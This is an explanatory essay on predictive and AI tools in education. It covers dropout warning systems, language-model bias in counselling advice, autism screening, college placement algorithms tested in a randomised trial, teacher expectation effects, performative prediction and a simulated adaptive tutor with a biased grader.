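Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gives schools a risk estimate for each pupil from sixth to ninth grade, with no funding tied to it. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used nearly ten years of records to test whether the estimates were accurate and whether they helped pupils. They found that the system correctly sorted pupils by their risk of dropping out. It may also have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

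Perdomo and colleagues say this is because dropping out depends heavily on the school and district a pupil attends. Once staff know that a school has a very low graduation rate, a separate score for each pupil adds little. They argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently by choosing schools and districts, without individual predictions. Even an accurate warning may change nothing, because it doesn't give a school more staff or show which kind of help would work.

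Lieberman cites an investigation by The Markup, a news organisation, which found in 2023 that the system was wrong about students of colour far more often than about white students. A false warning in Wisconsin brings no funding to make up for it, and may mainly lower a teacher's expectations of the pupil.

### Language models as school counsellors

Nevada and Wisconsin use models built to predict one outcome. A counsellor can use a general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots, to assess almost any placement without the school buying a special system.

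Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, tested how language models' opinions about students change with a student's background. They wrote 900 short descriptions of students, covering ten situations such as course placement, selection for gifted programmes and college advice. Each description had 15 versions that differed only in how they labelled the student. The neutral version said "a student", and the others gave a race and gender, a social class or an immigrant background. Six models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek acted as an experienced school counsellor and answered three multiple-choice questions about every version, which produced 243,000 answers scored from 1 to 4. On course placement, for example, 1 meant a remedial track and 4 an advanced one.

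Social class made the largest difference. When the description contained little except the label, the models rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points below those of the neutral student and affluent students' 0.39 above, a gap of almost one full step on the scale. College advice followed the same pattern, with low-income students 0.42 below and affluent students 0.47 above. The models were also more likely to steer affluent students towards advanced courses.

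The racial results were less uniform. In college advice, the models favoured Asian students, in line with a familiar stereotype, but they also rated Black girls 0.37 above the neutral student, whereas studies of teachers tend to find that they underestimate Black students. In selection for gifted programmes, the models rated Hispanic boys 0.28 below the neutral student. When a description was negative but vague, with a student described as disengaged but no grades given, the models rated nearly every labelled group above the neutral student. The models may have learned to avoid sounding prejudiced, which would itself create a bias.

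The bias was smaller when the model had more detail about the student. The average difference from the neutral student, ignoring its direction, was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete facts such as grades and attendance. For the social class labels, it fell from 0.31 when the model saw only the label to 0.08 when it also saw average grades and attendance. Some of the remaining difference is probably chance, because random differences don't cancel out when their direction is ignored.

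A real student's file contains grades, so the smaller figures are the better guide to what a school would see. Even these are not negligible. Because each answer is a whole number, an average shift of 0.08 could mean that the label moved 8 in every 100 students by one step. Those would mostly be borderline students, for whom one step can mean a different course. However, only 111 of the 756 combinations of group, situation and level of detail showed a statistically significant difference. The models also had to answer with a single letter and could not ask for more information, as a counsellor normally would.

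The six models tested included GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek's version 3.2 models. OpenAI, Google and xAI have since released newer models, and the figures can't be applied to those because the six differed from one another. The finding about detail is more likely to last, because a model given few facts about a student has little information besides the label.

### Screening tools and AI-written plans

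AI tools for special education do two separate jobs. Some help to detect a disability, and others help to write the plan that follows.

The screening tools with the clearest published error rates come from medicine. *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping* (Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues, 2023) tested a tablet app that shows toddlers short films and uses the camera to record their gaze and movements. The app flagged about 43 of the 49 autistic children (88%) and about 63 of the 328 typically developing children (19%). Only about four in ten of the flagged children were autistic, because the study included far more typically developing children.

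Another design avoids some errors by giving no result in some cases. Megerian, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder*, studied a tool that combines a parent's answers, a doctor's answers and analysts' ratings of home videos. It gave no result for about two thirds of 425 children whose development had caused concern. It was right 81% of the time when it found autism and 98% of the time when it ruled autism out. The children without a result still needed a specialist, so the tool shortens the wait for some families but not most.

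Neither tool decides whether a child enters special education, since a medical diagnosis does not by itself make a child eligible under IDEA.

Language models have spread fastest as a tool for writing the plan. In a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US research and advocacy group, 57% of special education teachers said they had used AI in the previous school year to help with an IEP or a similar plan, up from 39% a year earlier. About 15% said they had used it to write an entire plan.

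The plan sets out the services a child will get and how much time the child will spend outside regular classes, though a draft alone does not place anyone. A teacher who asks for a plan for "a ten-year-old with a learning disability" gives the software little more than a label, and Adamczyk and colleagues found the most bias under that condition. Full test results and the teacher's notes would probably produce a better draft, but they would also put a child's private records into the software. The time saved could benefit children too, since many schools have few staff for evaluations. The survey measured how often teachers use AI, but not whether the plans are better or worse.

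### The rules that apply

The European Union has the broadest law on such systems. Its AI Act lists as high-risk any AI system that assigns people to schools, evaluates what they have learned, or assesses the level of education a person should receive. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

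The Act makes an exception for a system that only does preparatory work for a human assessment or performs a narrow procedural task. The exception does not cover profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate a person. A score like Nevada's would therefore be high-risk even if a teacher made the final choice. A tool that only tidied the wording of a teacher's plan might qualify for the exception.

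In the United States, IDEA's rule against placing a child on the basis of a single measure also applies to software, so a model's score can prompt an evaluation but cannot replace one. Nevada's at-risk funding has no such limit. The *Nevada Revised Statutes* currently define at-risk pupils as the fifth who need the most extra help to graduate, and allow the State Board to identify them by a single measure.

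The law marks out a fixed 20% of students, whether or not results improve. The Nevada Department of Education's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives a graduation rate of 85.4% for the class of 2025, up from 81.6% a year earlier, so fewer than 15% of students now fail to graduate on time. Marking out more students than that may be sensible, since a cut-off that matched the failure rate exactly would leave no room for error.

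Officials have been reconsidering both the measure and the one-fifth limit. In September 2025 the State Board was reviewing its choice of measure, and the alternatives included chronic absence and direct certification (Nevada Commission on School Funding, 2025). Most other states rely mainly on family poverty. In March 2024 the Commission voted to remove the limit from the law and let the State Board set the number of pupils every two years (Nevada Commission on School Funding, *Bill Draft Request*, 2026). The limit was still in the law in May 2026. The Commission may request only one bill for a regular legislative session, and the at-risk definition was one of four topics under consideration for that bill.

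## What happened when an algorithm placed college students?

Nevada moved all its schools to the new score at once, which left no students under the old rule for comparison. Seven community colleges in New York introduced their algorithm as an experiment. In 2016 and 2017, they randomly assigned new students to be placed by either a standard test or a model that also used high-school grades. Researchers followed the students for nine terms.

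The colleges had to decide whether a student could start college-level mathematics or English or had to take a remedial course first. Remedial courses cost tuition but earn no credit towards a degree. Colleges traditionally used a standardised test, most often the College Board's ACCUPLACER, and placed everyone who scored above a cut-off in the college-level course. Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill (2024), in *College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment*, report that nearly three-quarters of community colleges now use more than one measure.

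### How the colleges built the algorithm

Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan (2023), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment*, describe a separate model for each college and subject. The researchers took records of students who had entered between 2011 and 2014 and kept only those who had gone straight into a college-level course, because only they had a grade to predict. From these records they estimated a formula:

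chance of a C or better = a + b × (high-school average) + c × (test scores) + other factors

The other factors included the number of years since high school and whether the student had an ordinary diploma or an equivalency certificate. Some colleges added class rank or state exam results. The formula had to be simple because the colleges' software could do little more than add and compare, and students expected a placement right after the test.

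The models were only modestly accurate. Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024) report in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* that test scores typically explained less than 1% of the variation in who passed English and about 10% in mathematics. High-school grades explained roughly another 10% in each subject. About 37% of the students in the trial had no high-school average on file.

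Faculty in each department chose the cut-off, the lowest predicted chance of passing they would accept. The researchers gave them a spreadsheet showing how many students each cut-off would admit and how many of those would pass. In Bergman and colleagues' made-up example, the test admits 40 of every 100 students to college-level English, and 60% of them pass. An algorithm with a 45% cut-off would admit 75, and 60% would still pass, because the test had turned away many capable students. The number who do not pass would also rise, from 16 to 30.

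Many departments chose cut-offs that kept the pass rate where it had been. The minimum predicted chance of passing ranged from 45% to 67% in English and from 26% to 73% in mathematics, so a student with a 50% chance of passing mathematics would be placed in the college-level course at one college and a remedial course at another. At four of the five colleges with a mathematics model, the mathematics cut-off was no higher than the English one, although Kopko and colleagues say that mathematics faculty were more cautious than English faculty. Fewer students moved up in mathematics, which may be due as much to their lower predicted chances as to cautious faculty.

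### Where the two methods disagreed

The follow-up covers 12,796 students, about half placed by each method. Nobody told the students which method had placed them. The researchers had the data to work out where both methods would have put each student.

In mathematics, 73% of the students placed by the algorithm would have received the same placement from the test, compared with 49% in English. The "bump-up" zone, where the algorithm assigned a college-level course and the test would have assigned a remedial one, included 16% of students in mathematics and 44% in English. The "bump-down" zone, where the reverse was true, included 10% in mathematics and 7% in English.

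The students in the two zones differed. In mathematics, bump-up students averaged about 81 out of 100 in high school and about 37 on the arithmetic test, while bump-down students averaged about 76 and 57. Within each zone, chance decided whether a student started in the college-level course or a remedial one, so the two groups were alike on average in every other respect. The later difference between them is the effect of the placement itself, which nobody could measure for a single pupil such as Daniel Hoffman.

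### One term and nine terms later

The algorithm placed 80% of students in college-level English, while the test placed 46%. In mathematics, the algorithm placed 43% in college-level courses and the test placed 37%. In the first term, 35% of students placed by the algorithm completed college-level English with a C or better, compared with 28% of those placed by the test. For college-level mathematics, the figures were 17% and 15%.

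Those averages include all the students whose placement did not change. The effects within the zones were much larger. For each zone, the table gives the percentage-point gap in completion of the college-level course between students the algorithm placed and students the test placed.

| Zone | Term 1 | Term 3 | Term 5 | Term 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump-up, mathematics | +20.8 | +10.2 | +9.3 | +7.6 |
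| Bump-up, English | +18.8 | +8.7 | +7.7 | +7.1 |
| Bump-down, mathematics | −15.2 | −7.9 | −6.5 | −5.2 |
| Bump-down, English | −17.8 | −8.1 | −6.0 | −6.5 |

Some of the first-term gap was unavoidable because students in a remedial course can rarely finish the college-level course in the same term. Among bump-up students, 3% of those the test sent to remedial mathematics finished the college-level course that term, compared with 24% of those the algorithm admitted to it.

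Most of the first-term gap then faded, with 34% to 38% of it left after nine terms in each of the four rows. Most of the narrowing happened by the third term, as students finished their remedial courses and moved on. The gap shrank more slowly after that, by another fifth to a third over the next six terms. By the ninth term, 69% of the bump-up students admitted to college-level mathematics had enrolled in such a course, compared with 54% of those sent to a remedial course. Remedial placement delayed many students and kept a smaller number out of the college-level course altogether. For every 15 extra students who enrolled, about 8 completed the course.

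The size of the lasting gap is uncertain. *The Long-Term Effects of Multiple Measures Assessment at SUNY Community Colleges* (Kopko and Daniels, 2023) reported a gain of about 9 points for students who moved up, and the full paper's 2024 revision lowered it to the figures in the table. Litschwartz and colleagues analysed the same colleges with different controls and found gains of 5.0 points in English and 5.3 in mathematics. The ninth-term losses among students who moved down are even less certain, because only 740 students moved down in English and 944 in mathematics. Litschwartz and colleagues estimated those losses at 7.0 points in English and 3.4 in mathematics, and the mathematics figure could easily be due to chance.

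Credits followed a different pattern from course completion. Students who moved down in English had earned 0.8 fewer college-level credits than their peers after one term and 3.6 fewer after nine, a little more than one ordinary course. The gap widened as both groups accumulated credits, but in relative terms the harm persisted without compounding, at 22% fewer credits at the start and 19% fewer at the end. The final difference is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require. Students who moved down in mathematics ended 0.9 credits behind, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

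Few of these effects lasted through to a degree. Among bump-up students in English, 20.5% of those placed by the algorithm had earned a credential or transferred to a four-year college by the ninth term, compared with 18.1% of those placed by the test. Across all 12,796 students, the rates under the two methods were almost identical, at about 23% and 24%. Students placed by the algorithm took 1.5 fewer remedial credits and 1.2 more college-level credits in mathematics and English, and Kopko and colleagues estimate that the total cost per student fell by $140. The colleges may have lost money, since they paid to run the new system and collected less tuition.

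### What a model cannot learn from admitted students

The researchers built the models from students whom the colleges had already admitted to college-level courses, then applied the models to everyone. This creates a selective labels problem, because a college knows how its admitted students did in English but not how the students it sent to remedial courses would have done in college-level English. When a model predicts that a student with good grades and a very low test score will pass, it is extrapolating from students with higher scores. Retraining on later classes would not remove the problem, because the algorithm would have decided who was in them.

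At one college, 99% of students in English and 93% in mathematics were eligible for the college-level course under at least one of the two placement methods. Because chance decided which method applied, Bergman and colleagues could observe results for a random sample of nearly every kind of student. They fitted one model to this full range and another only to students the test would have admitted, since those are the only results a college would ordinarily have. To measure how much accuracy was lost with the narrower records, they compared how well each model predicted results for students it had not seen.

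The error score was the average squared difference between a student's predicted chance of passing and the result, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0. Lower is better, and a model that gives every student a 50% chance scores 0.25. In mathematics the two models scored 0.23 and 0.22, so learning only from admitted students did almost no harm. In English the model fitted to admitted students scored 0.39, worse than giving everyone a 50% chance, while the other scored 0.23. The correlation between the two models' predictions for individual students was only 0.22 in English, compared with 0.94 in mathematics.

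This test covers one college and about 900 students in English. The model fitted to admitted students also had less data, which may explain part of its error. Even so, a college that checked its English model only against its own past admissions would not have seen the problem.

### Two readings of the same trial

Bergman and colleagues emphasise that the algorithm predicted passing better than the test did. Their evidence comes from students on whom the two methods disagreed. Students only the algorithm would admit earned 53% of the college-level English credits they attempted, compared with 41% for students only the test would admit. In mathematics the figures were 50% and 40%. Across all courses, students placed by the algorithm passed 63% of the college-level credits they attempted and those placed by the test passed 64%, although the algorithm admitted many more students.

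Bergman and colleagues also found that the algorithm treated equally capable students more alike. They compared how often each method admitted students from two groups who would do equally well in the college-level course. Suppose that 60% of all students would pass. If a test admits 50% of the white students who would pass and 30% of the Black students who would, the gap is 20 points. If it admits 30% of the white students who would fail and 15% of the Black students who would, the gap is 15 points. Weighting the gaps by the share of students who would pass and fail gives 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 15, or 18 points. The researchers call this an unwarranted disparity, because differences in how students would perform cannot explain it.

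Calculating unwarranted disparity requires knowing how students would do if admitted, so it was possible only at the college where the trial supplied nearly all the results. In mathematics there, the unwarranted disparity between white and Black students was 15 to 19 points with the test and 6 to 7 with the algorithm. Between men and women, it was about 13 points with the test and 2 with the algorithm. In English, the disparity between white and Black students was 21 points with the test and close to zero with the algorithm. The mathematics result is better evidence that the model itself was fairer than the test, because in English the algorithm apparently admitted almost everyone at that college, which leaves little room for a disparity.

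The effects on equity were mixed. Across the colleges, the algorithm raised placement in college-level English by 39 points for Black students and 30 for white students, but it raised placement in college-level math by 4 points for Hispanic students and 11 for white students. After nine terms, Kopko and colleagues detected no narrowing of the gaps between groups in completion of these courses.

Kopko and Daniels instead argue that access to college-level courses mattered more than accurate placement. If the algorithm had helped by matching students to the right course, the students it moved down to a remedial course should have done better afterward than similar students who skipped it. They did worse, by nearly as much as the students it moved up did better. Kopko and Daniels recommend using extra information only to raise placements, and warn against systems that can lower them.

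### Predicting success and predicting benefit

Both teams can be right because one asks who is likely to pass the college-level course, and the other asks who would do better by taking a remedial course first. The ninth-term results from Kopko and colleagues answer both questions. The table shows the percentage of students who had completed the college-level course with a C or better.

| Zone | Started in college-level course | Started in remedial course | Difference |
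|---|---|---|---|
| Bump-up, mathematics | 47.5 | 39.9 | 7.6 |
| Bump-down, mathematics | 44.7 | 39.5 | 5.2 |
| Bump-up, English | 53.3 | 46.2 | 7.1 |
| Bump-down, English | 45.2 | 38.7 | 6.5 |

Among students who started in the college-level course, those whom the algorithm favoured completed it more often than those whom the test favoured, by 3 points in mathematics and 8 in English. The algorithm was therefore better at predicting success. But both groups did better when they started in the college-level course, and by similar amounts. A student with a 45% chance of completing English after direct entry had a 39% chance after a remedial course. The algorithm correctly predicted that this student was less likely to pass than others, but the college lowered the student's chances by acting on the prediction. The algorithm misplaced such students in remedial courses, while the test would have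 placed them in the college-level course.

Bergman and colleagues then estimated the benefit of placement directly, measured by total credits earned. They used a machine-learning method that estimates how a placement's effect varies across kinds of student, and applied it to students who had been assigned to courses at random. The method predicted that only 10% of students would benefit from remedial mathematics and 6% from remedial English. Placing students by predicted benefit instead of their predicted chance of passing would change 63% of mathematics placements and 21% of English placements.

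The students predicted to gain from remedial mathematics had a higher high-school average than everyone else, 81 compared with 78, and higher algebra scores. In English, the students predicted to gain had lower grades than the others, 73 compared with 78. A college that sends its weakest students to remedial mathematics may therefore be choosing the wrong people, even if it predicts success well.

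These percentages are uncertain because they are predictions for the whole sample, including students whom both methods sent to remedial courses. The trial never placed any of those students directly in a college-level course, so the estimates for them depend on the same kind of extrapolation that failed in English. Counting credits also favours courses that carry credit, and is a poor measure of how much mathematics a student learned.

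Better prediction may still have helped indirectly, because faculty wanted to protect their pass rates and a more accurate model let them admit more students without lowering those rates. Lowering the old test's cut-off would also have admitted more students, but probably with lower pass rates. The trial had no group placed this way, so its results don't show how much of the gain a college could have had without an algorithm.

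### Twelve colleges together

Litschwartz and colleagues combined the New York trial with a similar trial at four colleges in Minnesota and one college in Wisconsin, for a total of 29,999 students. These five colleges used simple rules instead of a weighted formula. Students entered the college-level course if they met any of several thresholds, such as a high-school average or a test score, so nobody could move down.

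After nine terms, students who moved up were 7.6 percentage points more likely to have completed college-level English and 8.1 points more likely to have completed college-level mathematics, and they had earned about two more credits. The increase in credentials or transfers, about 1.5 points, was too small to distinguish from zero. Simple rules did at least as well as the formula on English completion, which rose 14.9 points in Minnesota and Wisconsin, where colleges used rules, and 5.0 points in New York, where they used the formula. However, the students in Minnesota and Wisconsin did not earn detectably more credits in total.

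Across all 29,999 students, the new placement methods had no significant effect on completing a mathematics or English course, earning credits or earning credentials. The old and new methods gave the same placement to 81% of students in mathematics and 68% in English, and the losses of the New York students who moved down offset some of the gains. A college that adopts such a system but changes few placements would probably see little change in its average outcomes.

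Litschwartz and colleagues also report that students with high-school averages below 3.0 on a four-point scale gained 13.9 points in English, while those above it gained 5.5. This would strongly support admitting weaker students, but the two groups' labels may be reversed. Among students whom the test sent to remedial English, 44% of those listed as having lower grades completed the college-level course, compared with 30% of those listed as having higher grades. If the labels are reversed, stronger students gained more. Both groups gained in either case, though the smaller gain is less certain.

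Students with low scores on both measures are the largest group about whom the trials offer no direct evidence. This group, which both methods sent to remedial courses, made up 62% of the students tested in mathematics and 25% of those tested in English. Remedial teaching might help some of them, since they are the least prepared, or it might hold them back as it did the students nearer the cut-off. Litschwartz and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data. Many colleges have since begun to let students take the college-level course and a support course in the same term. The research centre behind both trials planned new placement experiments at such colleges.

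## How can a system's own decisions make its errors look correct?

The New York colleges could find the students their algorithm had misplaced because random assignment put similar students in different courses. Without an experiment, a college sees only the records that its own placements produce, which can make a wrong placement look right. The track may teach students less, so that a label that was wrong at first becomes accurate. Teachers may treat students differently because of the label, with the same result. Or the track may give students only easy work, so that the records understate what they can do.

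These causes call for different remedies. A student the track has held back needs more teaching, while a student whose ability doesn't show in the records needs a better test.

### When the track makes the label true

Suppose a school puts children in a support class if they are more than a year behind in reading, and it places a girl there who is only half a year behind because of an unlucky test score. In a regular class she would gain a year of reading each year, but the support class covers only 60% as much. After three years she has lost another 1.2 years and is 1.7 years behind, so an accurate retest will seem to confirm the original placement. She didn't meet the cutoff when the school placed her, but she does now, and nobody can tell from the new score alone that the placement caused the change.

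In the New York trial, remedial English made marginal students less likely to finish the college-level course. A college that saw only the remedial students' results could easily have taken them as proof that these students were weak. In Germany, by contrast, the track had no detectable effect on marginal students' later earnings, so a track does not always cause the results expected of its students.

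A placement changes both a student's teaching and their label, so it is often hard to tell which did the damage. *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) describes a 1966 experiment by Flowers that compared two groups with similar test scores. Teachers taught one group at a moderately higher level for a year. In one school, that group's IQ was 5.1 points higher than the other's at the end, and in a second school there was no apparent difference. Even the 5.1 points could have come from the harder work, the teachers' belief that the group was abler, or both.

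### When the label changes how teachers act

The best-known test of the effect of teachers' beliefs began in 1965. For *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, Rosenthal and Jacobson (1968) gave the children of an elementary school an ordinary IQ test and told the teachers that it could predict which children were about to improve quickly. They then picked about a fifth of the children at random and gave the teachers their names as the ones likely to improve. Within a year, those 65 children had gained an average of 12.2 IQ points, compared with 8.4 for the 255 others.

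Nearly all of the difference came from the two youngest grades. The named first-graders gained 27.4 points against 12.0 for their classmates, and the named second-graders gained 16.5 against 7.0. In the four older grades, the advantage was between −0.7 and 3.4 points. The result therefore depends on 19 children. Jussim (2007) reports in *Teacher Expectations* that the difference disappears without five scores that rose by implausible amounts, one of them from 17 to 110. Rosenthal and Jacobson disclosed in a footnote that a repeat of the experiment in two Midwestern schools had found no advantage in total IQ.

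Raudenbush combined 18 such experiments and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, or about 1.7 IQ points. The results ranged from −0.13 to 0.55, and much of the variation depended on how long teachers had known their pupils before receiving the false information. The longer they had known them, the smaller the effect. In one experiment, teachers received the names after months of contact with the children, and 61% said afterwards that they had not expected those children to improve.

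The false test result in these experiments resembled the risk score an early-warning system gives a teacher. On this evidence, a wrong score would do the most harm if the teacher received it before meeting the student, which is also when a school is likely to find a score most useful.

Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that teachers' expectations affect students, but that the effects are usually small and more likely to fade than to build up. They thought that expectations predict results mainly because teachers judge their students fairly accurately. They noted that the effects may be powerful for students from stigmatised groups, for whom a false label is most worrying.

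Most of these experiments raised teachers' expectations, for example by telling them that a randomly chosen child would do well, because it would be hard to justify telling them that such a child was slow. The experiments therefore give only indirect evidence about the harm of a false low label.

Recent studies have used ordinary school records instead. Hill and Jones (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, analysed about 2.5 million records from North Carolina, where teachers rated each student's mastery of a subject on a four-level scale before they saw the state test results. Students rated one level higher scored 0.84 standard deviations higher, mostly because teachers give strong students high ratings. To separate the effect of the rating from its accuracy, they relied on differences in how generously teachers rate similar students. They measured each teacher's generosity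 from students taught in other years, then followed the same students as they moved between stricter and more generous teachers.

A rating one level higher raised a student's test score by 0.067 standard deviations, about a twelfth of the raw gap. Hill and Jones checked whether next year's teacher appeared to affect this year's score, which is impossible, and found almost no effect. The students whose ratings depended on the teacher's generosity were more likely than the average student to be poor, nonwhite and low-scoring. Most were probably near the boundary between two levels, like the marginal students in other placement decisions.

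The gain was gone a year later unless the student had the same teacher again. For students who did, a higher rating the year before was linked to a gain of about 0.18 standard deviations, although the estimate is imprecise. This suggests the effect lasts as long as the teacher's belief does. One teacher's opinion usually stops mattering when the student moves to another teacher, but the next teacher receives any label in the student's file.

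How beliefs affect learning is less clear. *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom* (Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,026 first-graders in Germany. Teachers' expectations predicted how much the children learned, but their feedback explained little of the link. Hill and Jones cite earlier work in which the strongest candidate explanations were a warmer classroom climate and more challenging material. If harder material is the main explanation, a label affects learning partly by changing what the child is taught, even if the child never changes classrooms.

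*Teacher Expectations Matter* (Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang, 2020) found effects that lasted much longer than a year. It used a national survey in which two tenth-grade teachers each stated how far they expected the same student to go in education. The study concluded from cases where the two disagreed that higher expectations made students more likely to finish college. The method assumes that such disagreements are mistakes. If one teacher had seen a real talent that the other had missed, some of the apparent effect would come from accurate judgement. But a lasting effect is plausible, because tenth-graders are about to choose courses and decide whether to apply to college, and those choices are harder to reverse than a year's test score.

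Papageorge and colleagues also found that teachers were too optimistic about students in general, and more so about white students than Black students, so if optimism helps, white students were getting more of that help.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The machine-learning paper *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of performative predictions, meaning predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. In its example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

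They illustrate the mathematics with a biased coin, and the same calculation can describe a school. Suppose a school has two equally large groups of students and that, with no predictions, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would pass a course. The school then starts using a model, and teachers put more effort into students with a higher predicted chance of passing. For every 10 points by which a student's predicted chance is above or below 50%, the actual chance rises or falls by 3 points. Each year the school retrains the model on the latest results.

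| Year | Predicted, group A | Actual, group A | Predicted, group B | Actual, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 63% | 40% | 37% |
| 2 | 63% | 63.9% | 37% | 36.1% |
| 3 | 63.9% | 64.2% | 36.1% | 35.8% |
| Eventually | 64.3% | 64.3% | 35.7% | 35.7% |

In the first year, group A does better than predicted and group B does worse, so the model seems to have underestimated the gap between them. After a few years, the predictions match the results and retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Comparing its predictions with the results would reveal no error, although the model has widened the gap from 20 points to nearly 29.

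The most accurate model would be worse for group B than the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues define the performative optimum as the model with the lowest error on the results it brings about. Here, it predicts 75% for group A and 25% for group B, and the actual rates become 67.5% and 32.5%. Its average squared error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable model, because results are easier to predict when their rates are further from 50%. A school that chose between the two models by accuracy would pick the one that left a wider gap between the groups.

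Retraining settles in this example because the teachers' response is moderate. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles whenever small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, it may never settle. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved that when a model strongly influences the data, retraining with a suitable penalty on extreme estimates converges on the direction of the "stable signal", the part of the pattern that the model does not affect.

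In the school example, the stable signal is group A's original lead. Retraining keeps group A ahead, as it should, but exaggerates the lead. Hardt's result would not remove measurement bias. If a test always understates one group's ability, that bias is also part of the stable signal, and a model retrained on the test's results will keep it.

### A tutor that keeps its low estimate

An adaptive tutoring program makes a small placement decision every time it chooses an exercise. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026) studied how a slightly unfair grader could affect a long series of these choices. Unlike a college that has no results for the students it turns away, the tutor has a full record for every student, but its own choices shape that record.

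In the model, each student has a hidden true ability between 0 and 1. The tutor estimates this ability, raising the estimate after a right answer and lowering it after a wrong one. Each item has a difficulty on the same scale, and the tutor picks the item whose difficulty is closest to its estimate. A language model grades the answers. It marks a share e of one group's correct answers wrong, for example because those students write non-standard English, and grades everyone else's answers perfectly.

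The chance of a right answer depends on the gap between ability and difficulty:

chance of a right answer = s(0.7 × (ability − difficulty))

Here, s is the logistic function, s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If the item's difficulty exactly matches the student's ability, the student's chance of answering correctly is s(0), or 50%. The tutor always aims for this match, so its target success rate, p*, is 50%.

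Suppose a student's ability is 0.60 and the grader fails 5% of her correct answers. When the tutor gives her items of difficulty 0.60, she gets half of them right, but the grader passes only 47.5%. The tutor therefore lowers the difficulty until the grader passes 50%. To reach that rate, she must get 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or 52.6%, of the items right, which happens at a difficulty of 0.45. Her records now match those of a student with an ability of 0.45, who would be expected to succeed on half the items at that level, so each new answer seems to confirm the tutor's wrong estimate.

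In the simplified version of the model, students learn only if the difficulty is within a distance w of their ability, and otherwise slowly forget. The tutor adjusts the difficulty until the success rate it sees equals its target:

(1 − e) × true success rate = p*

The true success rate is therefore p* ÷ (1 − e). It rises as the grader gets worse, because the tutor has to choose easier items to make up for the lost marks. Learning stops when the items are so easy that their difficulty is w below the student's ability. If s(w) is the success rate at that point, then the threshold e* satisfies p* ÷ (1 − e*) = s(w), and so:

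e* = 1 − p* ÷ s(w)

Kamalov and colleagues set w at 0.12. With the factor of 0.7 included, the success rate at the edge of the learning range is s(0.084), or 52.1%, and the threshold is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.521, or about 0.040. The threshold is low because the learning range is narrow. Students succeed on 50% of items that match their ability and 52.1% of items just too easy to teach them anything, so a grader that marks 4% of correct answers wrong can hide the difference.

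| Share of correct answers that the grader fails | True success rate when the tutor settles | Difficulty served to a student of ability 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 0.60 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 0.57 |
| 4% | 52.1% | 0.48 |
| 5% | 52.6% | 0.45 |
| 15% | 58.8% | 0.09 |

Any error above zero gives the student easier work and a lower estimate than she deserves. If the error exceeds the threshold, she also stops learning, so a mistake in the records becomes a real gap in ability.

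### What the simulation found

Kamalov and colleagues then simulated 10,000 students doing 100 exercises each, with a grader that was unfair to a fifth of the students. The unfairly graded students and the rest started with the same average ability of 0.5 and learned at the same average rate. In this fuller version, learning becomes gradually less effective as the difficulty of the exercises moves away from the student's ability, instead of stopping suddenly.

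With an error rate of 5%, the affected students ended at an average ability of 0.884 and the others at 0.922, a gap of 0.038. The tutor's estimates were 0.593 and 0.682, a gap of 0.089, which is more than twice the real one. With an error rate of 15%, the real gap was 0.147, and the affected students had learned about two-thirds as much as the others.

These averages assume that everyone in the affected group faces the same error rate. In another version, error rates varied by student and averaged 5%. The worst-affected fifth averaged about 16%, and their final ability was 0.137 below that of the rest. A low average error rate can therefore hide serious harm to a few students.

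Kamalov and colleagues also tested a rule for escaping the loop. If a student's estimate stays well below the class's typical level for five exercises in a row, the tutor tries an item slightly harder than the estimate. A right answer raises the estimate to that item's level, and a wrong answer carries no penalty. With an error rate of 5%, this rule cut the gap from 0.038 to 0.003. Choosing a random difficulty one time in ten cut it only to 0.035, because the tutor soon returned to its low estimate.

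The rule may have succeeded less by discovering hidden ability than by raising estimates that were too low. A student whose estimate is correct has a 48% chance of getting the harder item right, and a student whose true ability is 0.30 above the estimate has a 53% chance, so a right answer is only weak evidence that the estimate is too low. But nearly all the estimates in the simulation were too low by the end, because the tutor lagged behind as students improved, so raising them was usually right. Students the grader treated fairly also gained from the rule, moving from 0.922 to 0.975. In a real class where some estimates were too high, the rule could leave students with work that was too hard.

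### How much the drift model can show

All the students in the study were simulated. Nobody has shown that real students stop learning when their success rate rises from 50% to 52%, and the size of the gap depends heavily on assumptions like this one. When Kamalov and colleagues let students learn from items that were too easy at a quarter of the normal speed, the gap at a 5% error rate fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The ability estimates were still far too low, averaging about 0.64 for students whose true ability was 0.97.

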